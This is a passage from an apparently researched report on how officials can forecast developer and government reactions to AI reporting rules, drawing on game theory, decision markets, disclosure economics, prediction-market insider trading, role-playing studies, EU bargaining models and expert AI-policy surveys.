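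This developer can credibly convey at most two categories. If it wanted to inflate her estimate by only $5 million, it could convey three. If it wanted to inflate her estimate by $25 million or more, she should ignore whatever it says. A company that wants the highest possible estimate will make the same complaint whatever the truth is, and many comments on proposed rules probably come close to this.

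Crawford and Sobel's result covers a single conversation in which lying has no consequences. A company that will deal with the same agency for years has a reputation to protect, and one that makes a sworn statement risks a penalty. The official can also ask someone with opposing interests, such as a rival that the rule would exempt. These are reasons to give a developer's statement more weight than the basic model implies, but only if there is a fair chance that someone will eventually discover a lie.

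### When the forecast affects the decision

The proof that the Brier score rewards honest reports assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, so paying for accuracy may not get around cheap talk when they have other motives.

Suppose the official asks a company's head of policy how likely the company is to comply if she adopts the rule, and offers to pay him $1,000 × (1 − Brier score). He knows that the probability is 0.9. If she adopts the rule, he would earn $910 on average by answering honestly and $270 by answering 0.1. But the rule would cost his company $1 million, and a low forecast may persuade her to drop it. If she does, she has no outcome to score and pays him nothing, so lying costs him at most $910 on average. A lie that lowers the chance of adoption by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1,000 to the company. If the lie were certain to make her drop the rule,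 she would have to raise the $1,000 to about $1.1 million for him to earn more by answering honestly than the company would save by his lying. That is more than the rule would cost the company.

The bias can also go the other way, because a large developer that expects a rule to hurt smaller rivals more than itself has a reason to promise full compliance.

Choosing experts with no stake in the rule removes this motive, but Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified another in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Suppose an official will adopt whichever of two draft rules has the higher forecast of compliance. An expert knows that the probability of compliance is 0.6 for draft A and 0.1 for draft B. If he reports both honestly, she adopts A, and his expected Brier score is 0.24. If he instead reports 0.05 for A, she adopts B, and his expected score improves to 0.09, since lower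 Brier scores are better. He gains by steering her to the draft that is less likely to be obeyed, because its outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike can prevent this, but they constructed an asymmetric scoring rule that does so for a single expert.

A decision market is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each option, whose prices determine which option an official chooses. The operator cancels trades on the rejected options. Suppose the prices put compliance at 0.6 for draft A and 0.8 for draft B, and a trader knows that the right figure for B is 0.5. If the trader pushed B's price down to 0.5, the official would adopt A and the operator would cancel the trader's B trades. The trader does better to stop at 0.61, because the official still adopts B and the trades stand. If the market pays traders for improving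 its Brier score, this partial correction earns 0.3² − 0.11² = 0.078, while the full correction would be worth 0.09 but pays nothing because the trades are canceled. The official ends up with the worse draft and a price that is still too high. Othman and Sandholm showed that traders can manipulate the decision in this way under any such payment formula, as long as the official always takes the draft with the highest price.

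Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues (2011) showed how to fix this in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*. The official chooses at random, giving every option at least a small chance, and the operator divides each payment by the probability of the option she chose. If the official adopts the draft with the higher price 95 percent of the time and the other draft 5 percent of the time, a trader who fully corrects B's price has only a 5 percent chance that her trades will count. But they pay 20 times as much if they do, so her expected gain is the full 0.09, while stopping at 0.61 is still worth only 0.078. Chen and colleagues also proved that the randomness is necessary, because traders have no incentive to be honest about an option that has no chance of being chosen.

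Legislatures do not choose laws by lottery, and a governor would struggle to justify signing the worse of two bills because of a random draw. Giving the worse draft only a 1 percent chance would make the lottery less objectionable, but the market operator would then have to multiply the payments on that draft by 100. An agency has more room to randomize small decisions, such as which developers must file in the first year. Even a full lottery would not remove the incentive to distort the forecast for a trader whose employer would lose a million dollars if the rule passed.

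Honest conditional prices can mislead as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, gives an example in which Democratic policies always produce 3 percentage points more economic growth than Republican ones. There is a 25 percent chance of an oil strike, which would boost growth under either party and raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent. Traders who understand all this will forecast growth of 5.3 percent if the Democrats win and 3.9 percent if the Republicans do. The difference is only 1.4 points because an oil strike is more likely to have happened if the Republicans win.

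An accident could distort forecasts about a reporting rule in the same way that the oil does in the column's example. Legislators are more likely to pass a rule after a serious accident, and developers may also be more willing to share information then, whether or not a rule requires it. A high forecast of reporting "if adopted" would therefore partly reflect the accident. The column suggests opening a second set of markets today on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. In the example, everyone will know by then whether anyone has struck oil, and the difference between the two expected prices is exactly 3 points. The column acknowledges that this works only if the traders have learned the relevant facts by the eve of the decision. They will not know about an accident that a developer has disclosed to legislators in confidence.

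### Reading silence

Sometimes a developer can prove what it says, for instance by publishing a test result that an outside laboratory has confirmed. It can then withhold the result but cannot lie about it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that in this situation others will infer from a developer's silence that the result is unfavorable.

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers judge each company by the score they expect it to have. If no company published its score, customers would assume each had a 50, so companies scoring above 50 would publish. Customers would then assume the remaining companies had a 25, so those above 25 would publish too, then those above 12.5, and so on until only a company scoring zero had no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked fully, officials would not need a disclosure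 rule for such scores, and forecasters could assume that any unpublished score was very low.

It stops early if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Say that publishing a score costs a company the equivalent of 15 points, because competitors learn something from it. A company with score x is left with x − 15 if it publishes. If all companies below x stay silent, customers judge them at x/2. The company at the boundary is indifferent between the two:

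x − 15 = x/2, so x = 30.

Companies below 30 stay silent, and customers judge them at 15. A company with a score of 29 knows customers are underrating it, but publishing would leave it with only 14 after the cost of 15. The cutoff is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody publishes. Costs of this kind are plausible for AI, since rivals may learn a good deal about a developer's strategy from its compute total.

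The cutoff falls when disclosure costs less or brings more benefit. Kolt and colleagues propose a principle of reciprocity, under which developers receive others' safety information only if they contribute their own. Commercially sensitive training details would go only to governments. If the reports a company received were worth 10 points to it, the net cost of taking part would fall from 15 to 5 and the cutoff from 30 to 10. The incentive is weakest at the start, when there are few reports to receive, so the first developers would need some other reason to join.

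Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) identified a different obstacle, which is that a silent company may have nothing to disclose. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing is free, but half the companies never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Customers then judge a silent company by the average score across untested companies, whose expected score is 50, and tested companies that are hiding a bad result. A company publishes only if its score beats that average, which is about 41. If only one company in ten is untested, the cutoff is still about 24, so nearly a quarter of the tested companies can stay silent because customers cannot distinguish them from the untested ones.

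How likely a silent company is to be hiding a result therefore depends on how common testing is. The likelihood is about 29 percent when half of all companies are untested and about 68 percent when one in ten is. If a rule only required developers to run a test and say publicly that they had, silent developers could no longer pass as untested, which would put pressure on them to publish their scores.

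Incidents are harder because the safest companies have none to report and, without an outside auditor, can't prove that they aren't hiding any. Unraveling therefore can't begin. The quarterly confirmations in the Commerce Department's proposal would have partly solved this, because a company with something to hide would have had to lie to the government, which is riskier than saying nothing.

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that people draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or stay silent, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a more accurate guess, and the first earned more for a higher guess, so in theory the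 first player should have shown every number except perhaps 1.

In practice, the players who knew the secret number showed it when it was high and hid it when it was low. Many guessers were not skeptical enough and guessed too high when the number was hidden. The players with the secret had predicted this accurately on average, so hiding a low number often made sense. Guessers were too trusting when nobody told them the results between rounds, and regular feedback made them warier.

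An official who follows AI companies for a living is probably more suspicious than a laboratory volunteer. But she gets very little of the feedback that corrected the guessers' mistakes, since most withheld test results never come to light. Before reading anything into a developer's silence, she can at least explicitly estimate how much disclosure would harm the developer and how likely the developer is to have something to disclose.

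### Whether markets can draw out inside knowledge

Prediction markets, unlike questionnaires, let insiders profit anonymously from what they know. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, as saying that his site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Astral Codex Ten agrees that insider trading should only make prices more accurate, which is bad for other traders but good for people who want the information.

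Some employees of AI companies do seem to have traded on private information. OpenAI dismissed one in early 2026 for having "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as likely to reflect inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on when it would release GPT-5 and its video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser in 2025, Gizmodo reports, 13 brand-new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. This pattern is suspicious, but nobody has shown who owned the accounts.

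Prosecutors have described a Google case in much more detail, although the bets were not about AI. In May 2026 they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at the company, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on who would top Google's list of the year's most-searched people, and he allegedly had access to the internal data. Fortune (2026), citing the complaint, reported that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar and placed new bets when the data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. Other traders had given D4vd little chance, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through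 insider trading*.

If the allegations are true, the case supports Coplan's point that money can bring out facts that outsiders lack. It is less encouraging for an official who wants a forecast about a candidate rule, because all these bets concerned product launches or search rankings, which draw many traders. In the small automated market described earlier, an insider who was certain of the answer could win at most $69 from the market maker. To offer her $10,000, the operator would have to make the market about 144 times as large and risk losing all of that money. Few employees would risk their jobs, let alone prison, for $10,000.

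Insider bets can also come too late to help an official drafting a rule, who needs to know the developer's reaction months ahead. Insiders have good reasons to wait, because plans can change and an early bet ties up their money. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came less than two days before the launch.

An insider may also be able to change the outcome. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words because traders had bet on whether anyone would say them. He later called it trolling. An executive who decides whether her company will sue over a reporting rule could likewise determine the outcome of a bet on the lawsuit, with higher stakes. The market price would end up accurate, but only because the bet had helped cause the lawsuit.

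Companies were slow to forbid such bets. In March, Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds about their policies for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), and few had explicit rules. OpenAI was an exception. It had banned the use of confidential information on these sites shortly before it dismissed its employee. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* found a few more companies with rules that spring, including the data storage company Seagate, and quoted a prediction that most would not act without a serious enforcement case. In a November filing, Apple restricted its employees' participation in these markets, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

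Insider trading enforcement in the United States has depended on whether the trader misused confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, as Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. American law does not forbid people to trade merely because they know more than others. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees prediction markets, set out this position in a February 2026 advisory reprinted by Mondo Visione. An employee can owe such a duty to her employer, and a trader who can influence the event being bet on may also break the rules, according to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026). A developer that let its staff bet might therefore remove the breach of duty but not the problem of influence, and it seems to have little reason to let its plans leak through a market price.

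The Commodity Exchange Act bars government employees from trading on nonpublic information about government action, according to *CFTC Cracking Down on Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (Today's General Counsel). The ban covers many of the people who know best whether an agency will delay or enforce a rule.

How far this law reaches is still in dispute. In September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. They argued that his bets were ordinary gambling, not swaps, a kind of financial contract that the Act covers, and that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform. They said that under their opponents' reading, even a charity raffle could count as a swap. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes a legal expert who expects the question to reach the Supreme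 Court. Lawyers at Debevoise wrote in Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* that courts around the country are grappling with it. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that it will also come up in the New York trial of a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) summarizes a rule the CFTC proposed in June on which types of event contracts exchanges may list.

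A win for the defendants would weaken the threat of prosecution under the Act, but it would not stop AI companies from firing employees who bet. Employees who know whether a developer will file a report or sue would still have a strong reason to stay out of the market, so the price would mostly reflect what outsiders already believe.

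## Experiments and track records from other disputes and regulations

Employees who know what a developer will do have good reasons to keep quiet, so an official will usually have to rely on outsiders' predictions. Researchers have compared predictions about strikes, takeovers, European laws and pollution rules with what happened, which gives some idea of how accurate outsiders are.

### Acting out a conflict

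In 1999 the New Zealand government split the rest of its state electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, wanted to know how the new companies would behave, so its executives played the rival managers in mock trading sessions. The results clashed so badly with the executives' beliefs that the executives ignored them. One of Contact's managers later said the exercise had "already foretold the future".

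In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested role-playing as a way to predict decisions. He gave people descriptions of real conflicts and a short list of possible decisions for each. Some students picked the decision they thought most likely, and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same by email. Other students acted the conflicts out. Each read a description of one role, then negotiated in a group for up to about an hour, and the group's decision was its forecast. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played the mediator.

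Green began with six conflicts, then later dropped one and added three. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives results for the eight that involved direct dealings between the parties.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-playing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
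| American football players seek a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company bids for a smaller one | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel managers argue over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
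| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists did no better than the students, and both groups barely beat chance. Neither long experience nor more time on the task helped the game theorists. This was a surprise, since the 77 people Green polled beforehand typically expected the game theorists to get 50 percent right and the role-players 40 percent. But he found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so he tested their judgment more than their theory. A model such as Crawford and Sobel's can explain why a company's complaints deserve little weight without predicting whether the company will sue.

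A single role-playing group is still wrong about two times in five. When Green used the groups' most common decision as the forecast for each conflict, he got seven of the eight right, compared with three for the game theorists. He estimated that ten role-plays would take about 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write a neutral description of the dispute.

The share of role-playing groups that reach an outcome can also serve as a rough probability. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and its publisher, Wiley, that ended with the contract being cancelled. Unaided judges had given that outcome a 12 percent chance, and role-playing had given it 42 percent. Both methods rated agreement as more likely, but role-playing gave a stronger warning of the cancellation, which an official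 worried about a lawsuit would want. Its Brier score was 0.34, compared with 0.77 for the judges (lower is better).

Asking one expert to imagine herself in the developer's position would be much cheaper than having groups act out the dispute, but this method did little better than chance when Green and his frequent collaborator, J. Scott Armstrong, tested it on nine conflicts in *Role Thinking* (2011). Students at a naval postgraduate school, whom they counted as experts, were right 31 percent of the time and novices 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for chance. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. Perhaps one person cannot keep track of how each side will respond to the other's moves.

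### Whether eight conflicts are enough

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers chose them themselves. Armstrong defended the original study, but he was not a neutral judge. He had supplied four of its six cases and most of the role-playing data. He also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' substantive concerns.

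When he left out each conflict in turn, role-playing made at least 42 percent fewer errors than the game theorists every time. Its advantage over unaided judgment was about as large in the easy cases as in the hard ones. The result therefore didn't depend on any single conflict or on an unusually difficult set of conflicts, but these checks don't show whether the cases resemble others that nobody studied.

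Critics had suggested that Green's conflicts were the wrong kind for game theory, so he chose three new ones of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy improved to 39 percent on these, but the role-players' was 63 percent. Role-playing came out ahead in all eight conflicts, which would happen only about once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good.

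The size of the advantage is much less certain. The 105 role-playing forecasts concern only eight outcomes, and accuracy ranged from 29 to 90 percent. Even if the eight were a random sample, average accuracy across all such conflicts could plausibly be from about 45 to 79 percent. Green also concedes that he mostly drew up the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over. An official has to write her list beforehand and may leave out what happens. An official listing reactions to the Commerce Department's proposal in September 2024 could easily have omitted the possibility that a new president would revoke the order behind it.

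Role-playing seems well suited to forecasting negotiations between a regulator and a few developers over a draft rule, because the parties are few, deal with one another directly, and have a lot at stake. It may be weaker when one side decides without the other, as in the conflict that Green dropped from his first study. That conflict concerned the board of a drug company and the users of one of its drugs, who took no part in the discussion. Game theorists predicted the board's decision 84 percent of the time and role-players 76 percent. A developer deciding privately whether to end a training run just short of a compute threshold is more like that board than like the striking nurses.

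Role-players also can't act on a fact nobody has told them. If a developer would fight a rule only because its compute total is above the threshold, the official needs two sets of role-plays, one with the total above the threshold and one with it below. She must still estimate which is true. She may have to repeat the role-plays when the company releases a new model or the draft changes, which would be expensive with people, though perhaps not with language models.

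### Structured analogies

People often forecast by comparison, usually with the first similar case that comes to mind. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, used a more disciplined method. Each expert listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar they were to the current one, and matched their outcomes to the possible decisions in the current conflict. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so the expert could not adjust it to fit a hunch.

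Across the same eight conflicts, 46 percent of these forecasts were right, compared with 32 percent for experts using unaided judgment. Accuracy rose to 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but that figure comes from a small sample. According to Green's 2003 thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, 41 experts made only 60 solo forecasts with the method, and the best-informed experts can have made only some of those. These experts may also have been better forecasters to begin with, or have had easier conflicts to predict.

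The method gives an official a list of cases that someone else can check. A company's former lobbyist might choose analogies that favor the company, but others could see which ones he chose. Experts with direct experience are hard to find because AI reporting rules are only a few years old. An expert predicting whether a developer will sign a new code might start with the Seoul commitments, but those were voluntary, which makes them a poor guide to a code with fines attached. A privacy or financial regulator may know of cases where enforcement was more similar, but the products in those cases probably changed more slowly than AI does. Since discussion between experts did not improve accuracy, the official could collect each expert's analogies separately.

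### Bargaining models of European law

Before developers react to a rule, legislators have to settle what it says. Robert Thomson and his colleagues collected data on how the European Union does this. The first version of their dataset (Thomson, Boerefijn and Stokman, 2004) covers 174 disputed issues in 70 European Commission proposals. For each issue, experts placed the 15 member states, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100. A later version has 331 issues, drawn from 349 interviews.

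One of the laws was itself a disclosure rule, covering public access to EU documents. *DEU II Selected proposals and issues, starting with the EU-15 cases* (2012) shows how the researchers placed the possible outcomes of a dispute over it on a numerical scale. A 0 meant that each institution would decide only on access to its own documents, while a 40 meant that it would also have some discretion over documents from the others.

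Besides each participant's position, the models use its power and its salience, meaning how much it cares about the issue. The simplest model, often called the compromise model, predicts a weighted average:

outcome = Σ(power × salience × position) / Σ(power × salience)

Suppose a state is deciding how quickly developers must report incidents, on a scale where 0 means no deadline and 100 means 24 hours. Developers want 20, with power of 60 and salience of 90. The bill's sponsors want 90, with power of 80 and salience of 50. The governor wants 50, with power of 100 and salience of 40. Multiplying power by salience gives weights of 5,400, 4,000 and 4,000, and the predicted outcome is 50.

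There is a theoretical reason to expect an average to work. In the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model from game theory, the parties choose the outcome x that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal, with each gain raised to the power of that party's strength. Let every party gain a large amount B from any deal, less a loss of s(x − p)², where s is its salience and p its position. When B is much bigger than the losses, taking logarithms turns the problem into choosing x to minimize

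Σ power × s × (x − p)²

and the answer is exactly the weighted average above. Christopher Achen made this connection in the project's book, *The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman and colleagues, 2006). The assumption is that everyone would much rather have a law than none, which is often a fair description of EU negotiations.

In the book's tests, the weighted average was among the most accurate models. More elaborate models based on the formal procedure, including who could propose or veto what, generally did worse. But even the good models missed by more than 20 points on average, so a prediction of 50 in the example above is compatible with both a loose deadline and a fairly strict one. Always guessing 50 would miss by an average of 25 points if outcomes were spread evenly over the scale, and by more if they tended to fall at the ends. Averages are especially awkward for yes-or-no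 issues, where 50 is not a possible outcome.

Researchers disagree about how much these comparisons prove. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, argues that the experts' scores contain too much error to distinguish most of the models. *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2013), which Thomson co-wrote, responds with simulated data showing that if the EU had followed the formal procedure, the procedural model would have predicted better than the simple one even with large errors in the scores. This makes a good case that measurement error did not create the simple model's lead over the procedural one, but the simple model is still imprecise. Junge and Koenig (2007) conclude that researchers should focus more on measuring preferences accurately. That seems right for AI rules too, where knowing what each company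 would accept is probably more useful than a better bargaining formula.

### The claim of 90 percent accuracy

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist and consultant, sells forecasts from a more complex model. It starts with much the same inputs, but simulates participants challenging one another and giving way under pressure. He has often cited an accuracy rate of about 90 percent, which he says comes from an evaluation at the CIA.

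Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who worked with an early version of the model called Policon, wrote favorably about it and found its forecasts more specific than those of the agency's analysts. He also reported that the analysts' forecasts scored well on accuracy, so a high hit rate was not unique to the model. A hit rate of 90 percent also means little without the full list of questions. If only ten of 100 pending bills pass, someone who predicts that every bill will fail is right 90 percent of the time.

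The European data offer a more open test. In those data, compromise and exchange explained changes in participants' positions better than the challenges in Bueno de Mesquita's older model did. That result came from researchers who had developed rival models, so they weren't disinterested either. Bueno de Mesquita objected in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* that the measurements fitted some theories better than others, but he praised the project because such comparisons are "exceptionally rare in political science".

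Bueno de Mesquita later tested a new version on EU data in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*. The new version beat its competitors in most tests, although one of its critical variables differed in only nine cases. This is respectable evidence that the model can compete with others, but it falls far short of establishing 90 percent accuracy on new questions. No independent assessment with a complete public list of forecasts has established that either. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* criticizes the "secret formulas" that consultants sell to governments and claim are successful. An official offered such a formula for AI policy could reasonably ask for its past forecasts, with dates, and compare them with the weighted average.

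Even the simple model needs to be applied carefully outside the EU. EU members bargain over many laws at once and expect to meet again, whereas a governor can end an American bill with a veto, as California's did with SB 1047. A model that averages positions will predict a moderate law and miss the possibility that no law passes. Because there are few AI developers, each mistake about their positions also causes a larger forecasting error. In the incident-reporting example, if the developers demand 20 in public but would privately settle for 50, using their private position moves the predicted outcome from 50 to 62. The model also doesn't predict whether developers will obey the law once it passes.

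### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

When agencies estimate what a rule will cost, they are also forecasting how companies will respond. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared such estimates with later findings for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and safety at work. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only three.

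Part of the explanation is that companies found cheaper ways to comply than anyone expected, which was common under rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Power companies in the American sulfur dioxide program, for example, cut emissions largely by burning low-sulfur coal, which had become cheaper to transport, and needed fewer expensive smokestack scrubbers than planners had assumed. For ordinary environmental and workplace rules, though, estimates of the cost *per unit* of reduction were too low about as often as too high.

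Much of the error in total costs came from the number of units. Agencies misjudged how much pollution there would have been without the rule, or assumed that more companies would comply than did. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each, but only 70 comply. The rule costs $70 million instead of $100 million, even though the agency estimated the cost per factory correctly, and the benefits are smaller too. An overestimated cost can therefore mean that a rule was easier to follow than expected or that many companies didn't follow it.

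Later reviews found weaker evidence that predicted costs tend to be too high. In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed 47 federal rules and found that agencies had overestimated costs only somewhat more often than they had underestimated them. Harrington returned to the subject in 2006 with a larger set of rules and found that estimates of both costs and benefits tended to be too high, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2014 case studies pointed to overestimates in some instances but had too little data for a general conclusion. None of these collections is a random sample, because reviewers can only study rules that have usable records. They support a modest suspicion that a predicted cost is too high, but not a standard discount for every estimate.

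For AI reporting rules, it helps to estimate the hours per company separately from the number of companies that comply. The Commerce Department's figure of 5,000 hours a year assumed 15 companies. With five, the total would have been about 1,700 hours, even if the estimate per company was correct. An agency that multiplies its hours per company by every company the rule covers implicitly forecasts full compliance.

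In AI, the error could easily run the other way, because a fixed compute threshold will cover more developers as training runs grow. An estimate based on today's companies may be too low within a few years. Cheaper compliance is also less clearly beneficial than it was for sulfur dioxide, where power companies that found cheaper ways to cut emissions still cut them. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model just below the threshold, it saves the cost of reporting, but the government doesn't get the report.

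## Expert panels and forecasting platforms on AI policy

Strikes and pollution rules are only a rough guide to how governments and developers will act on AI. Since 2023, researchers and forecasting sites have also asked experts and crowds directly about AI policy. Several of the larger surveys asked what governments and companies *should* do, and an official with few real forecasts may mistake the answers for predictions.

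### What experts favor and what they expect

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed 166 of the 379 experts they invited about compute thresholds and other triggers for oversight. The survey ran in September and October 2024, overlapping with the comment period on the Commerce Department's proposal. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies should notify the government when a model exceeds a compute threshold averaged 0.65. Participants were close to neutral on average about whether any threshold should depend on training compute (0.28), and they disagreed with one another more on this statement than on any other.

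A score of 0.65 measures how strongly a group of experts approves of a requirement, not a probability. Most of them would have no say in whether a government imposed the requirement or a company complied with it. Three months after the survey closed, Trump revoked the executive order that the American threshold came from.

The survey gives some indication that resistance might come from the private sector, whose participants averaged −0.17 on using compute thresholds to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. But only a handful of private companies train the largest models, and an employee who dislikes a rule may still work for a company that files every report on time. Participants also strongly agreed (1.44) that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold. This is the closest result to a prediction, but the word "may" means that nothing companies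 do could prove it wrong.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked specialists separately what they wanted and what they expected. Their mid-2024 study was a Policy Delphi, a form of the Delphi method that maps disagreements rather than seeking consensus. They invited 203 European specialists, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 different people. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

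The panelists rated each statement from 1 to 5 for likelihood and desirability. 86 percent considered strong international treaties or bodies for AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28 percent considered them likely. Nearly half wanted severe restrictions on larger models within a few years, and nearly half thought such restrictions unlikely. The researchers call this a desirability-probability gap, and it is mildly reassuring because people who confuse hopes with forecasts would have given similar ratings for both.

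The gap disappeared on the one item about how companies react to rules, which stated that EU regulation would hinder innovation and drive companies, investors and skilled workers to other parts of the world. About three-quarters of the panelists thought this undesirable, and only 19 percent thought it likely. They may have been right, but most of them were regulators, academics and campaigners, who would like to believe that regulation does no such harm. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the panel's makeup may explain why it did not see regulation as a threat to innovation.

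Nobody can score these answers, because "likely" has no number attached and the study did not define "severely restricted". For example, the US government cut off foreign access to two leading models for 18 days in June 2026, and both the panelists who had called severe restrictions likely and those who had called them unlikely could still claim to be right.

In a larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks under two scenarios. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before, compared with five if they took practical precautions. The experts named developers and public authorities as the parties most responsible for acting. They did not estimate how likely those parties were to act, although that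 determines which scenario applies.

In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used the IDEA protocol with six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy. Participants estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would be the first to build and acquire a certain very advanced kind of AI, if someone in the United States developed it by 2035. The average estimate was 34 percent, including 3 percentage points for a project in which the government legally compelled a private company. The specialists averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. Participants were very uncertain, with 90 percent ranges that ran on average from 11 to 61 percent.

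### The restriction that came two days late

Questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have firmer resolution criteria. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists, among others. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public.

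In Wave 9 of the survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of this happening by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50 percent chance by 2030.

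Those who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model that spring, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. The earliest trigger they considered plausible was Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2026 and lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Those who expected a later one argued that governments have less need to act if companies restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

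Another forecast from the same wave helps to interpret the 50 percent. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 percent chance by 2031. This estimate is rough, because both figures are medians from a whole panel, but it suggests that the experts did not think a government would wait for a disaster of that size before restricting a release.

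On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It sent the company an "is informed" letter, which imposes export controls on a single company without a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to the models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline (Fortune, 2026). The department ended the restriction on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and Fable 5 was back the next day.

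The letter did not meet LEAP's criteria because they required a restriction on a model's *release*, and both models were already out. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. If the letter had arrived four days earlier, the institute would have had to consider whether it counted.

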